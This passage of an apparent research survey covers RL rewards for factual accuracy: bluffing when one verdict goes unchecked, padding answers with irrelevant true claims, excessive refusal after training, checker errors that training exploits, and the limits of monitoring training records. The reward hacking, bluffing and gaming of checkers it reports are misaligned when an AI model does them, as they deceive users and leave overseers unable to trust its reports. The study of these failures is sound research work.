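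The main limitation is the multiple-choice test. As Atmakuru and Goyal point out, a model that picks a false statement from a list may never write it unprompted. Most questions also left the true answer out of the options. It appeared in only 39 of 200 TriviaQA questions checked, so the test mainly measured which falsehood a model preferred. On those 39, the model's choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while its choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. This also suggests a shift toward the false statement, but the sample is small. The probability of the model generating the false statement after the original question, a measure closer to ordinary writing, also rose sharply after the rewarded update.

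The same training that increased recall of false statements also improved accuracy on new questions, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 points on TriviaQA over two passes through the data. A developer who tracked only final answers would see the gain in accuracy but miss the increased recall. In a sample of rewarded reasoning, between 27% and 55% of sentences contained a false statement, so there were many to memorise.

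Finding these statements was fairly cheap. Building one TriviaQA test set cost about $35, or 3 to 6 cents for each false statement in the final set. But that price covers only one statement per rollout, from a selection of rollouts. Rewarding or penalising every reasoning step would require far more checking. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement might also suppress the exploration that makes reasoning work.

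### Paying for one verdict without checking it

Some rewards depend on a check for one kind of answer but not for another. Bottman and Oblomkov study this with a model that has to say whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. Testing can't fully confirm a "correct" answer, because a program can pass some tests and still have bugs. In their experiment, the model receives a fixed reward b for "correct" without any check. For "buggy", it receives r if the program fails on the supplied input, and nothing otherwise.

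On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding a failing input, so it is worth pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever earns more than the group's average. Honesty should therefore survive training if

pr/b > 1

One of the models, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, had a success rate of 0.735, and a bluff was worth b = 0.3. With r = 0.388, an honest attempt was worth 0.735 × 0.388 = 0.285, or 0.95 times as much as a bluff. Before this training, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy. After 20 steps it called none of them buggy, and it never recovered. With r = 0.817, an honest attempt was worth 0.60, twice as much as a bluff, and the model called 74% of buggy programs buggy after 100 steps.

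The abstention experiment follows the same rule. Adding λ to every reward makes "I don't know" worth λ without a check and a right answer worth 1 + λ, so the model keeps answering if p(1 + λ) is greater than λ. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on this task, on two coding models, and on several versions of Datalog, a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, many conditions had only one run, and none of the tasks involved open-ended factual writing. The rule helps predict the direction of training, but several of their results show where it is incomplete.

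Runs with a ratio just below 1 can recover, because training with a real check also improves p. On the easier logic task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. At 0.93, one run in two recovered. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, keeping the average reward the same, so that better attempts received no extra reward. All nine such runs with ratios below 1 collapsed. This is why they call honesty a race in which the model has to get better at honest attempts before bluffing replaces them.

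Runs just above 1 can first get worse. The training data also contains correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to say so there makes the model say it on buggy programs too. The fuller condition is

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this pull, and p now gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers between the two verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the correct programs. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding model's honesty fell to zero by step 30 and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have thought the reward had failed.

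A large reward for finding bugs causes the opposite error, in which models label correct programs "buggy". On the coding task, this happens above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. A measure that counted only detected bugs would have shown an improvement.

The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold on the easier logic task from r = 1.3b to r = b. Developers using standard GRPO therefore can't apply the simple ratio unchanged.

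On the logic task, the collapsed models still seemed to represent which verdict was true. A probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, still separated the two kinds of problem even though the models now gave nearly all of them the same verdict. This supports calling the behaviour bluffing, since training had changed the models' verdicts much more than their ability to distinguish the problems.

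Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding verified answers generously at first and cutting the reward once the success rate has risen. On the harder logic task, they first trained a model with rewards only for verified answers, then switched to a lower reward. The ratio at that lower reward was 0.92 for the original model but 1.07 for the better-trained one, which stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When the original model was trained with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to no more than 47% after 160 steps.

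## Fact-checkers as rewards: speed, cost and results

To reward true statements in long answers, a developer has to run a fact-checker on every training rollout. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and reported large drops in hallucination. Their methods differ mainly in how they keep the checking affordable and turn the verdicts into a reward.

### The budget

The cost of checking is roughly

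number of rollouts × claims per rollout × price per check

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, trained on about 3,900 prompts with four answers each, or about 15,700 answers in total. At 2 minutes an answer, the speed of the original VeriScore, checking them one after another would take about 520 hours. At 5 seconds an answer, it would take about 22 hours. Before training, the model made about 46 claims per answer on the test questions. At that rate, one pass through the training prompts would produce about 700,000 claims.

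The run would cost about $700 at a tenth of a cent per claim. It would cost $70,000 to $110,000 at the 10 to 15 cents per fact that Min and colleagues paid human checkers in 2023, and more than $800,000 at DeepFact-Eval's $1.16 per claim.

Chen and colleagues ran their own checking models instead of paying for each verdict. These were eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B running on 32 H100 GPUs. Training and generating rollouts took another 40 GPUs, so checking used about 44% of the hardware.

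### Faster checking

Most of Meta's speed-up came from running steps in parallel. The original VeriScore works through an answer largely in sequence. The faster version makes the same number of calls, but it sends all the sentences to the language model as a batch, runs the searches at the same time, and then judges the claims as a batch. If a search takes one second and judging a claim takes two, 40 claims take 120 seconds in sequence but little more than 3 seconds in parallel, provided there is enough hardware.

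*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reduces the work of checking by collecting the evidence before training. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google using a reference answer and stored up to ten web pages. During training, the checker used only those pages.

The cached pages cover what the reference answer mentioned, but the policy may write about something else. Caching therefore tends to raise the false-alarm rate of a checker that requires support for every claim. If the pages about Einstein don't mention where he gave his Nobel lecture, this checker will flag the true location, Gothenburg. Caching also tends to lower the detection rate of a checker that looks only for contradictions, which would pass a false location such as Stockholm.

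In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of narrowing the evidence. They checked claims from biographies against the web and then against only the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, and measured precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. Checking against ten stored web pages would probably cause a smaller loss.

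The checker in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also skips splitting an answer into claims. One call to Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer for conflicts with eight retrieved passages. This handles two to four times as many answers in the same time as checking claim by claim. However, it is more likely to miss errors in minor details, because the eight passages have to cover the entire answer, while the claim-by-claim version retrieves four shorter passages for every claim.

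### Checking before training

Earlier work mostly kept the fact-checker out of the training loop. FactTune, for example, used FActScore to choose answer pairs for DPO. FLAME, from 2024, added a fine-tuning stage that trained the model on its own answers to factual questions, to avoid training it on unfamiliar facts.

Checking answers before training does not necessarily mean checking fewer of them. Chen and colleagues had to check about 40,000 answers for their DPO pairs, more than twice as many as in their reinforcement learning run. The pairs also go out of date as training changes the model, because they contain only the mistakes of the model that wrote them.

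Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME with the original 70-billion-parameter model. Its factual precision on biographies was 2.6 points higher than the ordinary training pipeline's, compared with 5.6 points higher in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, as a judge model preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary pipeline's 51.2% of the time. In the rebuilt version, the figure was 37.7%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that the FLAME team had not released, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the method.

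### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues designed a reward with three terms, for factual precision, detail and answer quality. If an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, then

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × J

where J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

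Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and also slightly favours longer answers. A biography with 17 supported claims out of 20 scores 17/21 = 0.81 on the first term, still slightly less than one cut down to 5 true claims, which scores 5/6 = 0.83. If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers only the longer biography to the original model's, the longer one totals 0.91 and the shorter one 0.83. A detail weight of 0.1 would also put the longer one ahead, by 1.10 to 1.01, before any bonus from the judge.

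They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first on selected example answers and then with this reward, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers:

| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 |
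| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 |

Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, so the hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time, so the model had not become less helpful overall as it became more accurate. The largest gain in supported claims was on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1% of the time on that set. Some of the extra claims may have been true but irrelevant.

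Chen and colleagues also trained versions with different parts of the reward. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
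| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o least preferred the answers from the version with the highest precision. When trained only for precision and detail, the model added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker scores such an answer highly on both precision and detail.

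The judge's bonus corrected this. The main model became more detailed even though its reward counted only precision and quality, with the detail weight set to zero.

The DPO version reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Checking during training therefore seems to have improved the quality of the answers much more than their accuracy. The comparison is not quite fair to DPO, because its training pairs did not take quality into account. With online training on precision alone, the preference rate was 43.5%, so about two thirds of the gap in preference rate between DPO and the main model came from adding the judge's bonus.

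The study also compared two existing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code caused the lower precision. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, 55.0% and 68.0% of the time respectively, which is a reason not to use a judge's general preference as a reward for accuracy. Chen and colleagues' own trained model also reasons before answering and is more precise than the model it started from, so reasoning first does not necessarily increase hallucination.

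### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one contradicted claim therefore gets the same reward as an answer with ten.

A reward given only to fully correct answers provides little guidance when most answers contain an error. If 10% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a 20-claim answer is fully correct only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. A group of eight rollouts then has about a 35% chance of containing no fully correct answer, and such a group provides no training signal. If 20% of claims are false, that chance rises to about 90%. A graded reward avoids this problem because an answer with two errors scores higher than one with five.

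An all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. With the same 10% error rate, a 5-claim answer is fully correct 59% of the time, nearly five times as often as a 20-claim one. The researchers saw this in training when they imposed only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy earned its rewards with answers too short to be useful. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

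They trained Qwen3 8B with several rewards and measured the share of false claims in its biographies and in its answers about other subjects. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 55.0% |
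| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR cut the hallucination rate by 39.3%. On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model was mostly leaving out false claims.

Binary RAR reduced hallucination by only 3 points more than the graded reward did for the 8B model, though by 9 points more for the smaller Qwen3 4B. For the 8B model, the two rewards differed more in answer quality. The graded reward here lacked the quality bonus that Chen and colleagues added, and their own model's answers were also less popular when they left the bonus out. The comparison is therefore good evidence against rewarding VeriScore alone, but weaker evidence against graded rewards in general. The Binary RAR researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark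 score fell by more than 10%, which helps to explain why Binary RAR's scores held up so well.

When the researchers turned VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to answers above 50% precision and 0 to the rest, quality still fell on AlpacaEval. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the model to write true but less relevant statements. Using a factuality rating from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. The researchers conclude that the reward needs to be both binary and based on a verdict on the whole answer.

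Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller difference between an all-or-nothing reward and one equal to the share of supported claims. The graded reward made individual claims slightly more accurate, but that advantage largely disappeared when they counted fully correct answers.

Their main experiments combined three tasks: short questions with known answers, long questions about a supplied document, and long questions without one. For a long answer, the reward was 1 if the evidence supported every claim, minus up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for giving too little information. They built the questions without documents from trivia that the model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, to limit the number of prompts it had no chance of answering well. For each question,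 the checker had search results that the model could not see.

Accuracy rose, but the answers became shorter. On LongFact, the share of Qwen3 4B's claims that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. By these figures, the average answer lost about two false claims and six true ones. The results were better on biographies, where the model knew much less. The share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, and the number of correct claims per answer rose slightly, from about 5 to 6.

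The share of fully correct biographies also rose, from 5.0% to 44.2%. This measure counts a refusal as correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of requests, so refusals may account for most of the gain.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. When they gave a bonus for matching the original model's number of claims, answers became longer but less accurate. A bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's added few claims, apparently because the judge penalized the original answers for false statements. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker worked better than preliminary runs with Gemini Flash, which was less strict.

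### Checking the reasoning

A reward for the final answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, try to prevent this by scoring each sentence of the reasoning. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), gives a sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither, as with "Wait, let me think". The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

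FSPO then adjusts the training signal for individual sentences within each answer. Suppose a rollout has an advantage of +0.75 because its final answer is right, but one sentence in its reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona. FSPO changes the advantage for that sentence to −0.75, so training makes it less probable. If a rollout has a negative advantage, FSPO makes the advantage positive for any supported sentence. The sentence scores also provide a training signal even when every final answer in the group is wrong.

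The checking is fairly simple because the training questions come with relevant Wikipedia passages, so nobody has to search for evidence. A classifier called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with the passages. Li and Ng trained on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 maths problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval than ordinary GRPO on the same training questions, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

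In HaluEval, however, the model picks the correct one of two answers, so the largest gain was in recognising false statements rather than avoiding them when writing. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions gave no better results on HaluEval than training on 2,000.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning in a similar way but gives one score to the whole rollout. The reward is the sum of +1 or −1 for the format, the share of facts in the reasoning that the evidence supports, and a score for the final answer. The final answer scores +2 if it is right, +1 if the model declines to answer, and −1 if it is wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining gives a higher average score whenever p is below two thirds.

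After KnowRL training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's share of wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions, so the whole improvement came from declining more often. Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with TruthRL's three-way reward, which does not score the reasoning, and it got 61.0% wrong. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. On a second model, the three-way reward led to fewer errors on SimpleQA, but KnowRL led to clearly fewer on a Chinese version of the test (52.3% against 62.0%).

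The released version of KnowRL declines even more often. Amatya and colleagues gave it 500 SimpleQA questions, and it declined 93.0% of them, up from 10.2% for the original model. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because the measure leaves out refusals. The number of right answers fell from nine to two. When they trained the model themselves with the settings in the KnowRL paper, it did not behave this way, but with the higher learning rate in the released code, it declined nearly everything. A formatting fault in the code also hid more than half of the facts in the reasoning from the checker, but fixing it did not stop the refusals.

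Checking long reasoning costs more because it adds many claims, and Wang and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve results. It helped on questions with a supplied document but made results worse on LongFact. They suggest that the checker counted tentative ideas as errors even when the model later corrected them. As a compromise, they had the model summarise its reasoning and gave the checker only the summary.

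### Rewards that resist padding

Several designs from 2026 try to stop a model from raising its score with extra claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), every claim has a fixed cost ε:

reward = number of true claims − ε × number of all claims

A claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above ε. With ε = 0.1, even adding a claim with an 80% chance of being false would raise it. The answer must also reach minimum scores for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness, or the whole rollout gets −1. An answer that drifts into immigration law would then get −1 instead of just missing a small bonus.

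*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, addresses how repetition can lower the measured rate of false claims. If an answer contains one true claim and one false one, half of its claims are false. Restating the true claim in four other ways lowers the rate to one in six without correcting anything. The Baichuan team therefore groups claims with the same meaning and counts each group once. They also vary the penalty for false claims according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

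Fact-checkers also can't detect what an answer leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* addresses this with rubrics that give no credit for padding with unrelated facts. Preparing a rubric takes work, but it can be reused for every rollout on the same question.

In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give verdicts that seem unreliable less influence on training. They estimate how strongly each verdict depends on the key piece of evidence and use this as a sign of its reliability. They report clear improvements in factuality on several models, with no loss of general reasoning ability.

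### Independent tests

A model can learn to satisfy the particular checker that rewards it, so a result is more convincing if a different checker confirms it. Most of the main studies used one for at least some of their tests:

| Study | Checker during training | Checker for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, with a fast version of VeriScore | VeriScore's original models; GPT-4o for quality |
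| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, looking for support |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search for LongFact and biographies; GPT-OSS-120B again for questions with documents |
| Li and Ng | HHEM-2.1 | a fine-tuned GPT-3, GPT-4 and known answers |

The evaluations differ in how independent they are of the training rewards. Chen and colleagues changed the models but kept the method, so an error in the method, such as giving credit for irrelevant facts, would affect both training and evaluation. Binary RAR's evaluation is more independent because it used other models and a different rule. Wang and colleagues' evaluation on questions with documents is the least independent, since the same model provided the reward and the final score.

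Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results by hand, citing a cost of about $4 per answer. That would have been too expensive for the whole training run, but at 10 to 15 cents per claim, people could have checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it for about $1,000. A 23-point drop in the hallucination rate would show up clearly in a sample of that size.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the same rewards. *Only Say What You Know* trained several models with the graded VeriScore reward and Binary RAR, then evaluated the models with GPT-5 on five benchmarks. Both rewards raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to about 68, but changed the scores of Qwen3 4B and 8B by less than a point. The score combines precision with the number of supported claims, so a model that made fewer false claims but also wrote less might show no gain.

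The method proposed in the same paper did better on all of these models, and it did all its fact-checking before training. The researchers used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove the unreliable material from the answer, and fine-tuned the model on the labelled reasoning and the revised answers. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.8 and Qwen3 8B reached 69.1, up from 65.6. Fact-checking during training is therefore not always the best use of a checker, although the team that made this comparison also proposed the alternative.

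Amatya and colleagues tested five factuality methods, including FLAME, KnowRL and Meta's, on one version of Llama 3.1 8B. None made the model substantially more accurate. But they tested Meta's method on a much smaller scale than the original study, training for 400 steps, about 11% of the full run, and adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original study. The reward barely changed during those 400 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a full run would achieve.

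The reward can give high scores to answers padded with true but irrelevant claims. In a version trained without the judge's bonus, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for precision. The judge's bonus adds at most 0.1, so it could not have outweighed that score. Training with the full reward did not make the padding worse. The trained model's biographies contained an average of 1.1 true but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the original model, because 400 steps were not enough for the model to learn to exploit the weakness.

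Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It was therefore more likely to penalise a supported claim than to reward an unsupported one. The annotators judged each claim from retrieved evidence and did no searches of their own, so the audit doesn't test whether VeriScore's searches find the right pages.

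## What optimisation does to a checker's errors

A checker's average error rate is a poor guide to how training against it will affect a model. Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that favour a particular kind of false answer can teach the model to write more answers of that kind.

### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is true. Take a checker with a detection rate s of 80% and a false-alarm rate f of 10%, which gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A true answer earns 1 − f = 0.9 on average and a false one earns 1 − s = 0.2, so the difference is

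(1 − f) − (1 − s) = s − f = 0.7

With a perfect checker, the difference s − f would be 1. Training therefore pushes towards true answers about 70% as strongly, but still in the right direction. The same factor shrinks measured changes between checkpoints.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified model of training with random errors. If s − f is above zero, wrong answers gradually die out, and the errors mainly affect how long that takes. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the same boundary at zero. SAFE's error rates on research reports give an s − f of about 0.19, so if its errors were random, training against it would run at roughly a fifth of full speed.

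A systematic error depends on a feature of the answer, such as its subject or wording. For example, a checker that looks for evidence against a claim will rarely find any if the claim is about an obscure person. Suppose a prompt asks for a scientist who changed careers, and the model can answer with a well-known scientist or an obscure one. Suppose also that the checker never rejects a true answer.

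| Subject of the answer | True answers | Detection rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known scientist | 70% | 90% | 0.73 |
| Obscure scientist | 20% | 10% | 0.92 |

Training favours answers about the obscure scientists, although most of those answers are false. If the model starts by choosing obscure scientists 10% of the time and ends by always choosing them, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.92 while the share of true answers falls from 65% to 20%. At the start, the checker detects 72% of false answers overall. A checker that detected the same share but made its errors at random would give average rewards of 0.78 for the well-known scientists and 0.43 for the obscure ones, so training would favour the well-known scientists.

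The model can exploit this error only if it can choose its subject. If the prompt names an obscure person, every rollout is about that person, and true answers score only 0.1 higher than false ones. Training then does little to correct the false answers, but it doesn't push the model towards obscure subjects.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in checkers and found that these errors could delay training, stop it early or make it collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, gives some of the figures. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only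 half the time did no such damage, because using it raised the reward too little. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it at the start.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model less often correct. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) They assume a fixed checker that gives rewards of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are false. The average reward is p, whatever the value of q, but

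share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up by 20 points and the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 40%. For a small training step,

change in correct share = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

and correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first.

Whether q grows depends on how a change in the model's parameters affects three groups of answers: correct ones (C), accepted errors (E) and rejected ones (R). For each group, let v be the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Then q grows if

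(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + q × |v_E − v_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. This might happen if training teaches a model to give exact dates instead of vague ones, and its accepted errors tend to have the most exact dates. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce themselves.

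In the simplest case, a question has three possible answers, one from each group, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each. If the accepted error is already more common than the correct answer, training increases its frequency relative to the correct answer. For example, if the model starts by giving the correct answer 20% of the time, the accepted error 60% and the rejected answer 20%, the correct answer becomes rarer from the first step and disappears with enough training. Real models share parameters between answers, so they may not follow this pattern.

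In a small simulation with shared parameters by Moya and colleagues, the outcome again depended on the starting point. The checker initially accepted two thirds of answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were false at the start, reward and correctness rose together throughout. When half were false, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were false, correctness first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, so an early check would have been misleadingly good.

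### What the training record cannot reveal

Developers keep detailed records of training, but they can't rely on these records to reveal errors that the checker accepted. If a checker accepts both 4 May and 9 May as an obscure person's birthday, it gives the same rewards whichever date is right. With the same random choices, the model therefore writes the same answers and receives the same updates in either case. The records are then identical, including every probability and gradient, so no program that reads only the records can determine which date is right.

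Moya and colleagues use this argument to rule out several guarantees, however long a record the same checker produces. A monitor can't reliably detect that accepted errors exist. A world in which every accepted answer is correct can produce the same record as one in which some are false, so the monitor's detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate. A developer who knows that some accepted answers are false still can't tell from the record which ones. No automatic adjustment based on the record is sure to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, since making "9 May" rarer helps in one world and does harm in the other.

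A penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same weakness. It limits how much the model changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. If that is 0.02, the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the checker can have changed by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. This keeps a rare error fairly rare, but it can also prevent training from removing a common one.

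The proofs concern guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. A monitor may still succeed in practice if it uses some outside knowledge, such as the fact that nobody publishes a novel before being born. The limits still apply if the checker rejects some correct answers, as fact-checkers do.

### Using audits to correct training

Audits, which are careful checks of a sample of accepted answers, supply information that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate h, the direction of parameter change that makes accepted errors more likely. Subtracting h from the ordinary update g would discourage those errors, but it might also discourage correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of h that points along g:

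corrected update = g − λ × [h − (g · h / |g|²) × g]

where λ sets the strength of the correction. For a small step, the correction by itself leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. If the developer audits a random quarter of accepted answers, each error found counts four times. The estimate is then right on average, but noisier.

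The theorem guarantees fewer accepted errors and more correct answers at a given moment if the audits cover all the accepted errors the model makes and the correction discourages those errors more strongly than the reward encourages them. It also depends on the checker never rejecting a correct answer. If the checker rejects some correct answers, accepted errors and correct answers can both decrease, because the model may lose rejected correct answers faster than it gains accepted correct ones.

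Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2 0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to turn six digits into twelve according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a mistake earlier on, so copying the hint always earned the reward. These are averages over five runs of 20 rounds:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
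|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing them all. Subtracting h without removing the part along g was slower at first, reaching 66% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, against 85% for the full method. It worked just as well in the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

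The test was favourable to audits because it had one obvious shortcut, which the model had already learned to use in fine-tuning, and a program could audit an answer perfectly at no cost. Auditing facts is much harder. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid human checkers, auditing a quarter of the roughly 15,700 answers in Meta's training run would cost about $16,000. The auditors would also make mistakes, as the specialists recruited by Huang and colleagues did, and the theory doesn't cover audits with systematic errors.

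Other experiments needed more frequent correction. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the arithmetic tasks with planted triggers, using an exact checker on every tenth step was enough when the trigger would otherwise have halted progress. Preventing a collapse required an exact checker on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

### Rubrics with a weak and a strong checker

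*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, provides more realistic evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions. A checking model decided whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They compared a weak checker, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models not used in the training judged the same answers.

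Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the checker had newly credited since the last evaluation. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
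| Wrong share of new credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

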